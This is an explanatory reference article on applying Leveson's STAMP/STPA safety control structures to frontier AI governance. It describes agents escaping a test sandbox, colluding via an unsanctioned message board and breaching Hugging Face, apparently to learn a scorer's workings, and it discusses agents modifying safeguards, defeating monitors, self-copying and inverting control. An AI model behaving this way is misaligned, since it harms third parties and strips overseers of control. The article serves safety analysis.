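# The safety control structure of frontier AI development: who can constrain whom, from legislatures to training runs

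## What a safety control structure is and how to read one

A safety control structure is a diagram of everyone and everything that can constrain a hazardous activity. Safety engineers draw it in levels, usually with a legislature at the top and a physical process at the bottom. Downward arrows show control, and upward arrows show information about the level below. Engineers have drawn such diagrams for airliners, public water supplies and military operations. The method also suits frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability, because many parties have some power to constrain them, including staff, directors, investors, regulators, courts, insurers and foreign governments. An analyst can use the diagram to check each constraint separately and find where there are none.

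Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the method in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and expanded it in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. Older accident models trace a chain of events back to a broken part or a mistaken operator. Leveson objects that the investigator chooses where the chain stops. Before an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a pilot typed "R" into the navigation computer instead of "ROZO", and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of that slip, from pilot error through airline training to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Each fully explains the sequence of events, but someone who picks only one will leave the other problems unfixed.

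Her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts from constraints, which are limits on how something may behave. For example, the power must stay off while the access door is open, or two aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart. In STAMP, an accident means that the people and machines responsible did not enforce a constraint, or that nobody had set one.

### Safety belongs to the whole system

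An engineer can measure a valve's reliability by testing it alone, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. Leveson therefore calls safety an emergent property, meaning a property of the whole system that arises from how its parts interact.

An accident at a batch chemical reactor in England shows that a system can be unsafe even when every component works. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water. The programmers had been told to make the software leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm on any fault. One day a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox after the catalyst had gone in, when the computer had only begun to increase the water. The software followed its specification, so the water flow stayed low, and the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air. The plant lacked a constraint that the water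 valve must open before the catalyst valve, and more reliable components would not have supplied it.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC, "area under the curve", is a common performance score). They argue that a model's results on tests of fairness, robustness or alignment describe a component, and that good results are necessary but not enough to show that the deployed system is safe. They also hold that AI is less novel than many of its safety researchers assume, so the lessons of older disasters apply. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) raises the opposite worry. It uses Leveson's method but concedes that if some future AI proves uncontrollable, nobody could build an effective control structure for it, and drawing one might have little value. That is a serious limit on the lowest link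 in the diagram, but it applies less to the links above, which determine whether anyone builds such a system.

### One loop, from a town's tap water

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from an everyday example. Leveson drew a control structure for drinking water in Ontario, Canada, when she analysed an *E. coli* contamination in a small town. A local utility adds chlorine to the water to kill bacteria. It then measures how much chlorine remains and also has samples analysed, which is more accurate but slower.

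The utility is the controller, a person, body or machine that can constrain how something else behaves. The water supply is the controlled process. Adding chlorine is a control action, a specific act by which the controller constrains the process, and the chlorine readings and sample results are feedback. The utility's staff cannot see the bacteria, so they act on their belief about the state of the water, which is their process model.

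The province is above the utility in the control structure. It writes the codes and sets up and funds the regulatory bodies, so the utility is itself a controlled process. Most boxes in a control structure are both controllers and controlled processes. A frontier developer, for example, controls its models and is controlled by a regulator, where one exists.

Bad feedback causes harm by making the controller's process model wrong. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and a signal indicated that it had. The signal reflected electrical power to the valve, not its position. The operators then made decisions that would have been sensible if the plant had been in the state they believed it was in.

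### Four conditions for control

Leveson takes from control theory four conditions that any controller has to meet, and credits them to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, writing in 1956:

1. The controller has a goal. In STAMP the goal is the safety constraint it must enforce.
2. The controller can affect the state of the process.
3. The controller has, or is, a model of the process.
4. The controller can find out what state the process is in.

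Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), writing about safety management with a focus on nuclear power, give nearly the same list: a system model, observability, controllability and a preference function. The preference function is useful because it allows for a controller with several goals, such as a company that wants both a safe product and an early launch.

A controller has to meet all of these conditions to be in control. For example, a water utility with chlorine but no test kit can't tell how much chlorine to add, and a laboratory that finds bacteria but has no power over the pumps can only telephone someone. The conditions apply at every level of the structure, but the model that a controller needs of what it controls differs from level to level. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of an oil refinery's manager, who needs to know the condition of the safety equipment and the training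 of the workforce. The chief executive of the parent company has a much less detailed model of each refinery, but needs a broader one that covers them all.

### Leveson's general diagram

Leveson's best-known drawing, of a typical regulated industry in the United States, has two columns. The left column covers development, meaning the design and manufacture of the product. The right column covers operation, and ends in a physical process with its sensors, its automated controller and the people who supervise both. The drawing builds on an earlier one by Jens Rasmussen and Inge Svedung, which had a single column and concentrated on operation. Leveson added a second column because an aircraft manufacturer may control only the development of its aircraft, while safety also depends on how airlines fly them.

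Both columns begin with Congress and the state legislatures, which pass legislation down and receive government reports, hearings, lobbying and news of accidents. The next level contains regulatory agencies, industry and user associations, unions, insurers and courts. They send regulations, standards, certification, case law and penalties down to company management, and receive incident reports, certification documents and whistleblowers' disclosures from below. Management turns all this into a safety policy, internal standards and a budget. Below management the columns separate, with project managers, designers and manufacturing staff on the left and operations managers and operators on the right. Information also passes between the columns. The manufacturer has to tell the operator what conditions its safety analysis assumed, and the operator has to report problems back. For an AI company,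 the left column would cover the training of a model and the right column its use.

Although the diagram includes a regulator, Leveson says that safety does not require a government one, only a suitable distribution of responsibility. She prefers that company management carry most of that responsibility because it directly controls design and operation. But in her 2004 paper, she predicts that as competition pushes firms to cut costs and reach the market sooner, governments will have to step in, and that otherwise people will turn to the courts.

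Delay complicates the choice, because standards can take years to write and the technology may have changed by then. A common remedy is to delegate decisions to lower levels, which get their information sooner. But Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook for practitioners, associate pushing responsibility downwards with organisations that have many accidents, because people at the bottom know their own part well but cannot see how it interacts with the others. I think the remedy is compatible with this warning, provided that lower levels act only on what they can see and somebody higher up still watches the interactions.

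### How a control action can be unsafe

The handbook teaches STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis built on STAMP. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, draws the control structure, then works out how and why each control action could become unsafe. Controllers can be of any kind, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) includes people, teams, computer programs and AI agents.

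A control action can be unsafe in four ways. Leveson and Thomas illustrate them with an aircraft's automatic brakes, and the right-hand column shows them for an imagined order to close a contaminated well.

| Kind of unsafe action | Automatic brakes | Order to close a well |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not act | No braking after landing, although the crew armed the system | The regulator leaves the contaminated well open |
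| The controller acts, and the act causes a hazard | Braking during a normal takeoff | The order closes the clean well, and the town depends on the dirty one |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts too long after touchdown | The order arrives after people have drunk the water |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft slows to taxi speed | The regulator reopens the well before the contamination clears |

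Leveson and Thomas hold that there are only four kinds of unsafe action. An action of the wrong strength or in the wrong direction belongs to the second kind. The fourth kind applies only to actions that last, such as a suspension, which can end too soon, and not to one-time actions such as a single fine. Whether an action is unsafe always depends on context. Braking, for example, is what brakes are meant to do, and it is unsafe only in some situations. The analysis also assumes the worst case, so an action still counts as unsafe when there is a backup system, because the backup might not work.

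### The record for each link

An arrow in a control structure shows that a channel for commands exists, but not that anyone has ever sent a command through it or that anyone obeys. That leaves out too much for a young industry, so the record for each link has five entries: controller, control action, controlled process, feedback and status.

The status labels are this reference's own and are not part of STAMP. A link is *used* if the controller has the authority to act and has done so. It is *held but unused* if the controller has the authority but has not used it. It is *voluntary* if the controller can act only as long as the controlled party consents, even if it has acted often. It is *missing* if a constraint needs enforcing and no one has the means to enforce it. A new statute or a first enforcement order can change a label. The labels record whether a control exists and has been used,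 not how good it is.

A reader can tell whether a control action is real by knowing who has the authority to take it, what channel they act through, whether they have ever done so, and how long it takes.

Most mistakes in reading a control structure come from confusing influence with authority. Air traffic controllers will respond when a pilot declares an emergency, but pilots do not command the controllers. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, found the same distinction around a Dutch city's software for assessing welfare claims. The municipal ombudsman has a supervisory mandate from the city council, and the municipality must cooperate with an investigation. Civil society groups have no formal authority over the municipality, so they publish research and press the bodies that do. In a control structure, their findings are feedback to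 another controller. Groups without formal office can still constrain others, however. Leveson's own diagram includes unions, which can win safety rules through collective bargaining.

Detection, diagnosis and response all have to finish before the loss occurs, so a power that takes two years to exercise can't prevent a harm that takes a week.

The water utility's row looks like this:

| Controller | Control action | Controlled process | Feedback | Status |
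|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local water utility | Sets the chlorine dose | The town's water supply | Chlorine readings (quick); sample analysis (slower, more accurate) | Used |

The utility is responsible for the dose and routinely acts on it through its own treatment works. Its weak point is that the more accurate of its two measurements arrives later.

Once the rows are complete, some faults are visible without further analysis, such as a controller with no feedback, a report that goes only to people who cannot act on it, or two controllers who can give conflicting orders. The findings also depend on the system boundary, which separates what the analyst treats as controllable from what the analyst treats as environment.

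Around a frontier developer, the levels run outwards from the training run:

- the training run and the model, under the developer's safety policy and technical staff
- the chief executive, the board and the investors
- employees acting outside their formal duties
- the released model, with the customers and other companies that run it
- national legislatures and regulators
- safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) and outside evaluators
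- courts and insurers
- international bodies

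## Published control structure diagrams of frontier AI

Researchers have drawn parts of the safety control structure for frontier AI, and fuller versions for some simpler AI systems. The smallest diagram has one controller and one controlled process, while the largest runs from the world's public down to individual workers. The evidence for the arrows also varies. Some diagrams draw on interviews with people inside the organisation, some on company documents, and one gives no sources.

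### One human and one AI system

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, by five members of the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, has the smallest diagram. In it, a human controller, such as the staff of a company that provides an AI service, directs a process that contains an AI system. The diagram covers the system's operation but not its design or training. Another figure sketches further layers for managers, executives, regulators and the law, but the analysis excludes them, as well as harms that arise between separate AI systems.

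To make a reusable list of causes of loss of control, the researchers asked how an advanced AI system could upset each part of the loop. In one entry, which concerns a kill switch, the AI has goals its designer did not intend and obeys a command only when obeying does not interfere with those goals. The human controller assumes the AI has the intended goals, so the controller has the wrong process model and lets the system run for too long.

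The layers left out of the loop appear in the list as causes. A company may operate without a safety constraint because no regulator set one, because the official guidance was too vague to turn into an operating rule, or because governments and companies could not agree on what the constraint should be. A single loop can show that a constraint is missing, but not which body should have set it. The researchers built the loop from Leveson and Thomas's handbook and the literature on AI risk, so it applies to many AI systems but gives no information about any particular company.

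### Inside a typical developer

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* applies STPA to a more detailed AI system, focusing on the loss of a developer's intellectual property. It concludes that STPA can reveal causes of harm that less structured analysis may miss.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on a developer's loss of control over its own code and infrastructure. It models a company whose engineers use an AI agent to write software. The diagram has three controllers: the company's safety and security oversight, a software engineer, and the coding agent. The engineer and the agent are also controlled processes, and the company's codebase is at the bottom. The system boundary is the edge of the company, so no regulator or investor appears as a controller.

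The company is a composite that Carlucci and colleagues assembled from the published safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, documents about particular models, an OpenAI post on how it monitors its coding agents, and Californian and European law. An appendix lists the sources for each group of assumed safeguards, such as human review of an agent's code before the company adopts it, so readers can check the assumptions. No real company necessarily has this exact structure. The three-controller drawing is also deliberately coarse. Elsewhere, they identify fifteen controllers in the same company and set out their links in a 21-row table.

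Carlucci and colleagues used the small diagram to look for control actions that could become unsafe. In their main example, the oversight staff shut down an instance of the agent only after it has produced something harmful. This could happen because the staff see the danger but the company's decision procedure takes too long, or because the warning sits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches them. Testing the model alone would not reveal either problem.

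The paper also has a diagram based on the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which maps activities instead of controllers and connects two activities wherever the output of one affects the other. FRAM is meant to show how ordinary variation in several activities can combine to cause an accident. Carlucci and colleagues map six activities, including writing code with the agent, reviewing the code, monitoring the agent and setting the company's policies.

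Policy-setting affects every other activity that involves the agent. If the company keeps granting exceptions and leaves its review rules unchanged while the agent's output grows, coding, review and monitoring become less strict together. The safeguards can weaken for the same reason even though a hierarchy diagram shows them as separate. Changing the model can have a similar effect immediately, because the monitors are still calibrated to the old one.

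These findings are hypotheses about how such a company could fail. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and did not confirm that any of the hazards occurs. A language model proposed many of the candidate scenarios, and the researchers warn that this can skew the selection. They add that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same documents, because choosing the losses, the boundary and the controllers takes judgement.

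### From society down to the developer

The diagram in the 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World* includes a level above the company. The essay shares its title with Leveson's book, and its writer modelled loss-of-control risks at the UK AI Security Institute in 2024. An AI agent and its user are at the bottom of the diagram. A research and development process produces the agent, and a deployment and monitoring system controls it. Company leadership oversees both. A box for society is above the leadership and contains regulators, courts, insurers and public associations.

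The writer adapted the drawing from Leveson's general diagram, without evidence for particular arrows, and calls it "ridiculously simplified". It serves to prompt questions about each controller, similar to Ashby's four conditions. For example, a company sees what its deployed agent does through logs, so anyone who falsifies the logs can hide the agent's actions from the company. A regulator might receive accurate reports but lack the staff to analyse them, or it might give in to lobbying.

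The drawing covers roughly the right range, from public institutions to model development. But it puts all of society in one box, so it cannot show whether any particular court or regulator can order a developer to do anything. More detailed versions may exist in government. According to the essay, Leveson's diagram was a starting point for some of the risk modelling at the UK institute.

*STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System*, published on a personal website, contains the most ambitious control structure diagram of frontier AI. It names no author, so readers cannot judge the writer's training in safety engineering or stake in the policies it recommends. The diagram is useful as a list of links to check, but any claim taken from the analysis needs support from another source.

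The top level is what the writer calls the global polity, from which most other controllers ultimately get their legitimacy. Below it are governments, divided into individual bodies. The United States has six, including Congress, the Federal Trade Commission and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports. China has three and the European Union two. Then come investors, about a dozen frontier developers, and suppliers of chips, computing capacity and energy. Publishers of open-weight models are beside the developers. The writer counts these publishers as controllers because free models limit what others can charge. Workers, consumers and citizens are at the bottom.

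The analysis counts 14 kinds of controller, 26 control actions and 65 ways those actions could be unsafe. It also labels each arrow with the source of its force, on a seven-step scale from coercion to open deliberation. The labels are meant to expose links that work differently from how they look. For example, a developer may present its safety policy as a commitment to humanity, but it can amend the policy itself and no outsider can enforce it. Investors examine a developer's finances carefully, but they learn about its models from benchmarks the developer selected. Competition authorities review mergers, but the writer believes power in this industry is concentrating through long contracts for computing capacity.

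Each of these claims is specific enough to test, which is a strength. But the analysis cites no sources for the arrows in its diagram, and it draws each developer as a single box, so it doesn't extend to training runs. The writer also promises that if someone adopts one of the 22 proposed remedies, the system will respond as predicted, because the prediction follows from the structure. That is too confident, since a remedy that relies on a wrong arrow may fail.

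### Better evidence from simpler systems

Researchers who study other AI systems have had more access to the people involved. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to a Dutch tool that warns doctors of blood infections in premature babies, a Canadian system that learns how much insulin to inject, and text-to-image programs for storyboards. For the insulin system, the lead author met monthly for eight months with two researchers, one of whom was developing the algorithm. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

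Rismani and colleagues examined whether the method works for AI and concluded that its main concepts and steps carry over but need adjusting for systems whose workings are opaque or whose outputs are complex. There is also less agreement about what counts as harm from AI, such as which images a generator should not produce, than about harms like plane crashes. The researchers found that the method lets analysts trace a harm back to someone able to reduce it, which is also the main reason to draw a control structure for a frontier developer.

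*System Safety for Health Information Technology*, an MIT technical report by Leveson, John Thomas, Eugenia Kim and Polly Harrington, uses STPA to examine systems at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, including software that helps doctors make clinical decisions.

De Troya and colleagues drew the fullest hierarchy, for a Dutch city's software for assessing welfare claims. At the top are the Senate, the House of Representatives and the Ministry of the Interior, followed by the city council and the aldermen, who commission the software and approve it before use. Below them are the software's manager, the caseworkers who use its recommendations, and the citizens who apply for benefits.

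The researchers first drafted a map from the city's public register of algorithms and other documents. Six people then corrected it in two workshops, and colours in the final version show which group contributed what. Municipal staff supplied most of the political levels. Civil society staff added routes for complaints, such as the data protection authority and the civil courts. Ombudsman staff added the least, and one said the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power".

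With this map, de Troya and colleagues traced a possible failure through several levels. Out-of-date records lead the software to make a wrong recommendation, and a caseworker who trusts the software accepts it. The citizen complains, and the city deals with that one case. But the city did not track the software's error rate, so staff might never notice a pattern and ask the developer for a correction. The researchers learned that the error rate was not tracked from an internal assessment that city staff shared with them. The public register recorded only that the assessment had taken place.

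### How the diagrams compare

The table compares the four diagrams of frontier AI with the Dutch map.

| Analysis | Top level | Bottom level | Controllers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* | A human controller | A process that contains an AI system | 1 | Safety handbook and research literature |
| Carlucci and colleagues | A developer's safety and security oversight | The developer's codebase | 3 | Public company documents and legislation |
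| *Engineering a Safer World* (the 2026 essay) | Society | An AI agent and its user | 4 above the agent | Leveson's general diagram and the writer's judgement |
| *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System* | The global polity | Workers, consumers and citizens | 14 kinds | No sources for the arrows |
| de Troya and colleagues | The Dutch Senate | Citizens who apply for benefits | At least 7 | Public register, internal documents, interviews and workshops |

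A diagram showing who can constrain a training run, and how, would have to extend from a legislature down to the run itself, name the institutions in between, and give evidence for each arrow. None of the diagrams examined does all of this. The anonymous analysis starts high enough and names many institutions, but it does not cover a developer's internal structure. Carlucci and colleagues cover that structure and document their assumptions, but they leave out everyone above the company. The Dutch map comes closest in method, although the researchers give the city a fictitious name and the software applies written rules to welfare claims.

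Placing the anonymous analysis on top of the drawing by Carlucci and colleagues would leave two gaps. The analysis ends with investors funding a developer, and the drawing begins with the developer's safety staff, so the combined diagram would omit the chief executive and the board, who can overrule or replace the safety staff. Only the 2026 essay draws that level, as a single box for company leadership. The combined diagram would also lack a training run at the bottom. The essay includes one in its box for research and development, but the box doesn't show who can start or stop a run.

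The Dutch case suggests why nobody in this group has filled the gap. De Troya and colleagues needed the municipality's cooperation to see how its controls worked, even though they were mapping only one piece of software in one city. Laws and company policies are public, but outsiders depend largely on what a frontier developer chooses to disclose to learn how it decides to continue a training run.

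The group of researchers is also small. Sean Fillingham co-wrote the single-loop analysis and the paper by Carlucci and colleagues, and Roel Dobbe co-wrote the three case studies and the Dutch map. So when two of these papers reach the same conclusion, they may also rest on the same assumptions.

### When an AI system acts on its controllers

Most of these diagrams place the AI system near the bottom, where others constrain it. The essay *Engineering a Safer World* argues that AI can also act on the levels above it. Agents have increasingly general abilities, so an agent could in principle interfere with any of its controllers, either because someone directs it to or because it pursues a goal nobody intended.

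The essay gives a mechanism for each level. Propaganda could distort public debate and, through it, a legislature's decisions. Lobbying and legal work could weaken regulators and courts. Inside a developer, an agent could sabotage research or gain access rights that let it defeat the monitoring. The essay also gives an example that requires no hostile act, in which AI takes over research work and leaves fewer people who could notice a problem and report it.

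An agent that copies itself onto other computers would undermine two of Ashby's conditions for control. The developer could not observe copies running outside its monitoring and would have a harder time affecting them. The essay therefore treats loss of control as a process that can reinforce itself. If an agent escapes its restrictions or a company makes an unwise release, the damage to one controller makes the next easier to weaken.

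Evidence for this argument is strongest at the lowest levels. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its internal coding agents can inspect the code of their own safeguards and may try to modify it. They also describe a slower process that requires no intent from the agent. The agent writes code, tests and documentation, which the company adds to its codebase, and later reads that material as context for new tasks. Over some months, the tests that should catch the agent's mistakes come to reflect its judgements. Carlucci and colleagues inferred this from how the activities depend on each other, and only a developer has the data to confirm it. For regulators and courts, the essay describes what could happen but gives no case of an AI system weakening either on its own initiative.

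An ordinary hierarchy diagram cannot properly show this kind of interference, because its control arrows only point down. An agent that rewrites the program that monitors it is controlling something above it, and the diagram has no arrow for that. Leveson's general diagram does show legislatures receiving lobbying from below, but lobbying is a message that legislators can reject, whereas an altered monitor may stop reporting.

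If an analyst added control arrows that point upwards, the diagram would contain loops in which each party controls the other, and it would no longer be clear who is at the top. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* mentions an extreme version from the wider literature, called control inversion, in which the AI comes to control the people who were supposed to control it.

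A hierarchy diagram also shows the structure at only one moment, but interference can change the structure. After a breach, a command channel may no longer work, and a copy of the agent that is missing from the diagram may be running. An analyst would need a series of diagrams to show how one failure led to the next.

Drawing a monitor and the system it monitors as separate boxes can also make the monitor look like an independent check when the two share a weakness. In the composite company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, the coding agent, its monitor and the first reviewer of its code are all frontier models. The company recognises that the monitor and the agent might collude because they are built in similar ways.

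Existing methods deal with parts of this problem. The single-loop analysis allows for cases where an AI in the controlled process causes a sensor or a human's process model to fail. FRAM can represent the loop in which an agent's code becomes the standard for judging its later code. However, FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it is poorly suited to an agent that is trying to defeat its controls. The single-loop analysis suggests that if an AI system could defeat every control, a diagram's one remaining use would be to show designers that they should not build the system.

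AI could also strengthen controllers. The essay suggests tools that trace an action to the AI responsible, forecasts that help governments react sooner, and assistants that protect users from deception. In a control structure, these would appear as better feedback or a better process model. But a regulator that relies on such a tool has to trust whoever built it, and the builder may be a developer it regulates. The analyst should therefore also record who supplies each controller's tools.

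## Where to draw the system boundary

The system boundary separates what can be controlled from the environment. Each analyst has drawn it in a different place, so the published diagrams of frontier AI start and end at different levels. Where the boundary sits determines which controllers appear in a diagram, and so which failures the analyst can find and which remedies they can recommend.

### The rule depends on whose losses count

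Leveson and Thomas describe a system as an abstraction that the analyst conceives. They advise engineers to draw the boundary around the parts that the system's designers have some control over. Their example is a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how close the nearest city is. Engineers can't control the wind and may have no say over where the city is, but they can control whether the plant releases the material. The release is therefore a hazard inside the system, even though the deaths, which are the loss, may happen outside it.

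Carlucci and colleagues state the rule more broadly, so that the system includes whatever the *stakeholders* have some control over. A plant has stakeholders who did not design it, such as a planning authority that might decide how close to the plant people can build houses. If the analyst counts the authority's losses too, the location of those houses becomes part of the system.

The analyst has to start with the losses. In the handbook's procedure, stakeholders say what they value, such as human life or a supply of electricity, and the analyst turns each value into a loss to prevent. The analyst can then draw the boundary around what those stakeholders control.

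### Why one analysis stops at the developer's edge

Carlucci and colleagues draw the system boundary around the company because the stakeholders they consider are the developer and its executives. They list six things the company could lose: intellectual property, integrity in its ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue or shareholder value, legal compliance, and human control over its code and infrastructure. The list does not include loss of life or damage to other organisations.

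They concede that this appears to understate the stakes. They argue that society is a separate stakeholder at a higher level, and that one event can have different consequences at each level. If someone steals a model, the company loses intellectual property, while society may face uncontrolled proliferation. Mixing the two levels, they say, would make the analysis too diffuse to produce actionable requirements. This is a sensible choice for a company's own safety team, because the team can take most of the findings to a colleague.

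The drawback is that harm to outsiders counts only when it also hurts the company, for example through a fine or bad publicity. If a developer's agent damages a business that never learns who was responsible, the developer may suffer very few of the losses on its own list.

Links to the outside world are also incomplete. Under SB 53, a 2025 California law, a developer must report safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Carlucci and colleagues include this duty in their table of control links, but the public documents they used do not identify who in the company must send the report, and the regulator that receives it is outside their system boundary.

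Analysts who agree on the boundary may still disagree about what is inside it. Carlucci and colleagues consider such variation normal for a qualitative method, which is meant to let others check the analyst's judgements but cannot remove them. Others can check those judgements only if analysts write them down, and Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to record any losses they exclude.

### Actors, phases and detail

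Besides deciding whose losses count, the analyst has to choose which actors to include, which phase of a model's life to cover and how much detail to show.

The rule does not determine which actors belong inside the boundary, because "some control" is a matter of degree. A developer that rents servers can choose the cloud company and negotiate the contract, but it can't give orders to the cloud company's engineers. It has similar control over a contractor that tests its models. It may have no control over a platform that hosts other people's models and data, yet its agents can reach it over the internet. An analyst who cares only about the developer's losses could leave all three outside, but one who also counts the platform's losses has to include the platform, whose staff control its servers.

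The system boundary can include one or more phases of a model's life: training, internal use (including testing) and public release. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* covers only operation, and Carlucci and colleagues cover only internal use. Controllers and safeguards differ between phases. For example, a model has no customers before its release. A diagram of a released product may therefore be wrong for the same model during testing.

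Too much detail can make a diagram hard to use. Carlucci and colleagues generated about 250 scenarios of things going wrong from a diagram with only three controllers. They found the scenarios too specific to work with and grouped them into about 30 general ones. A diagram of a whole country at that level of detail would be unmanageable.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 shows how much these choices matter. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet, and it switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents got out and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied private code.

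On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never intended to release. On the same day METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated through an unsanctioned message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

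OpenAI's report gives these dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared software service, and took it offline. Testing resumed on 7 July.
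- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident.
- On 20 July, after a new alert the day before, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved. It said so publicly the next day.

### The same incident inside three boundaries

The table shows what an analyst would find with each boundary. Each row adds controllers to the row above.

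| Boundary | Controllers that appear | Missing link | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Research teams, on-call responders, security leaders, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the board's Safety and Security Committee | From staff who saw early signs to someone who must decide whether to stop the test | Named decision-makers and a rule for when to pause |
| The developer, its suppliers and its victims | Hugging Face's security team; JFrog, which makes the shared software; Modal, a cloud company; a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1 | From a victim's investigation to the developer responsible | A standing contact for incidents and a duty to warn |
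| The national system | Legislatures, regulators, safety institutes, courts, outside investigators | From an independent investigator to the evidence, without the developer's permission | A public investigator with legal powers |

If the boundary is drawn around OpenAI, the problem is that the tests continued despite several warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report in much the same way. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but when the service failed a week later, the incident-response leaders did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. They had the wrong process model, and they repaired the service without dealing with the agents' cooperation.

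It is less clear whether someone had the power to stop the test and didn't use it, or whether nobody was sure who had it. OpenAI now promises to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart, and expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company also stopped training the research model on 25 July.

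OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company is judging its own remedy with hindsight, and the outside reviewers did not examine its plans. An earlier alert would not have been enough, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. The rule about pausing therefore looks more important than the extra monitoring.

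Even inside the company, it matters which phases of development the analysis covers. OpenAI reports that the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with the software and instructions of the public product. An analyst who examined only released products would have seen those safeguards and missed the danger. An analysis that began with the test would also start too late, because OpenAI found that agents had learned to use improvised message channels during training, and that training then reinforced the habit.

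Extending the boundary to include suppliers and victims reveals a different gap, because each company had only part of the evidence. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer and asked whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again about credentials that OpenAI's responders had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. A week passed between the end of the break-in and the conversation in which the two companies put their evidence together.

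The link between OpenAI and JFrog worked better. OpenAI reported the flaw in the shared software to JFrog on 6 July, a day after discovering the compromise. Security researchers have long had customs for reporting flaws to software makers, but warning a platform that one's own agents may be attacking it is a newer problem. A standing contact at each company would help, though it would not have prevented this intrusion, because agents were soon exploiting a separate, previously unknown flaw.

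Tests run by contractors raise a similar problem. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI described other incidents, involving the UK AI Security Institute and the security-testing firm Irregular, as separate from this one. When a contractor runs a test, the developer supplies the model and the contractor may supply the test environment, so the two firms share responsibility. Each could assume the other had checked the isolation or was watching the run. A diagram of either firm alone would put the other outside the system boundary and leave out this assumption. The obvious remedy is a contract that names who confirms the isolation, who can stop the test and who warns anyone it harms.

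Drawing the boundary at the national level raises the question of who investigates. Wijk and his co-authors worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, and they praise the company for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published review. It also excluded the earlier incidents in training and its own investigation process. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which is close to the period covered in practice, since almost every transcript the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. The review therefore covers little about the warnings of May and June, when OpenAI had its best chances to intervene.

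This investigation was voluntary. METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they admit they worried that a review might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

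METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings sooner. A commenter on the review's LessWrong page goes further and wants access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. The commenter suggests that the law should require this access for incidents above a set severity if companies will not grant it. The Hugging Face case supports this proposal, because the excluded questions were among the most important.

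A company is unlikely to reach that conclusion in its own report. OpenAI's plan covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, all of which the company can change itself. These are reasonable things for a developer to fix, but they are also what an analyst finds when the system boundary is drawn around the company.

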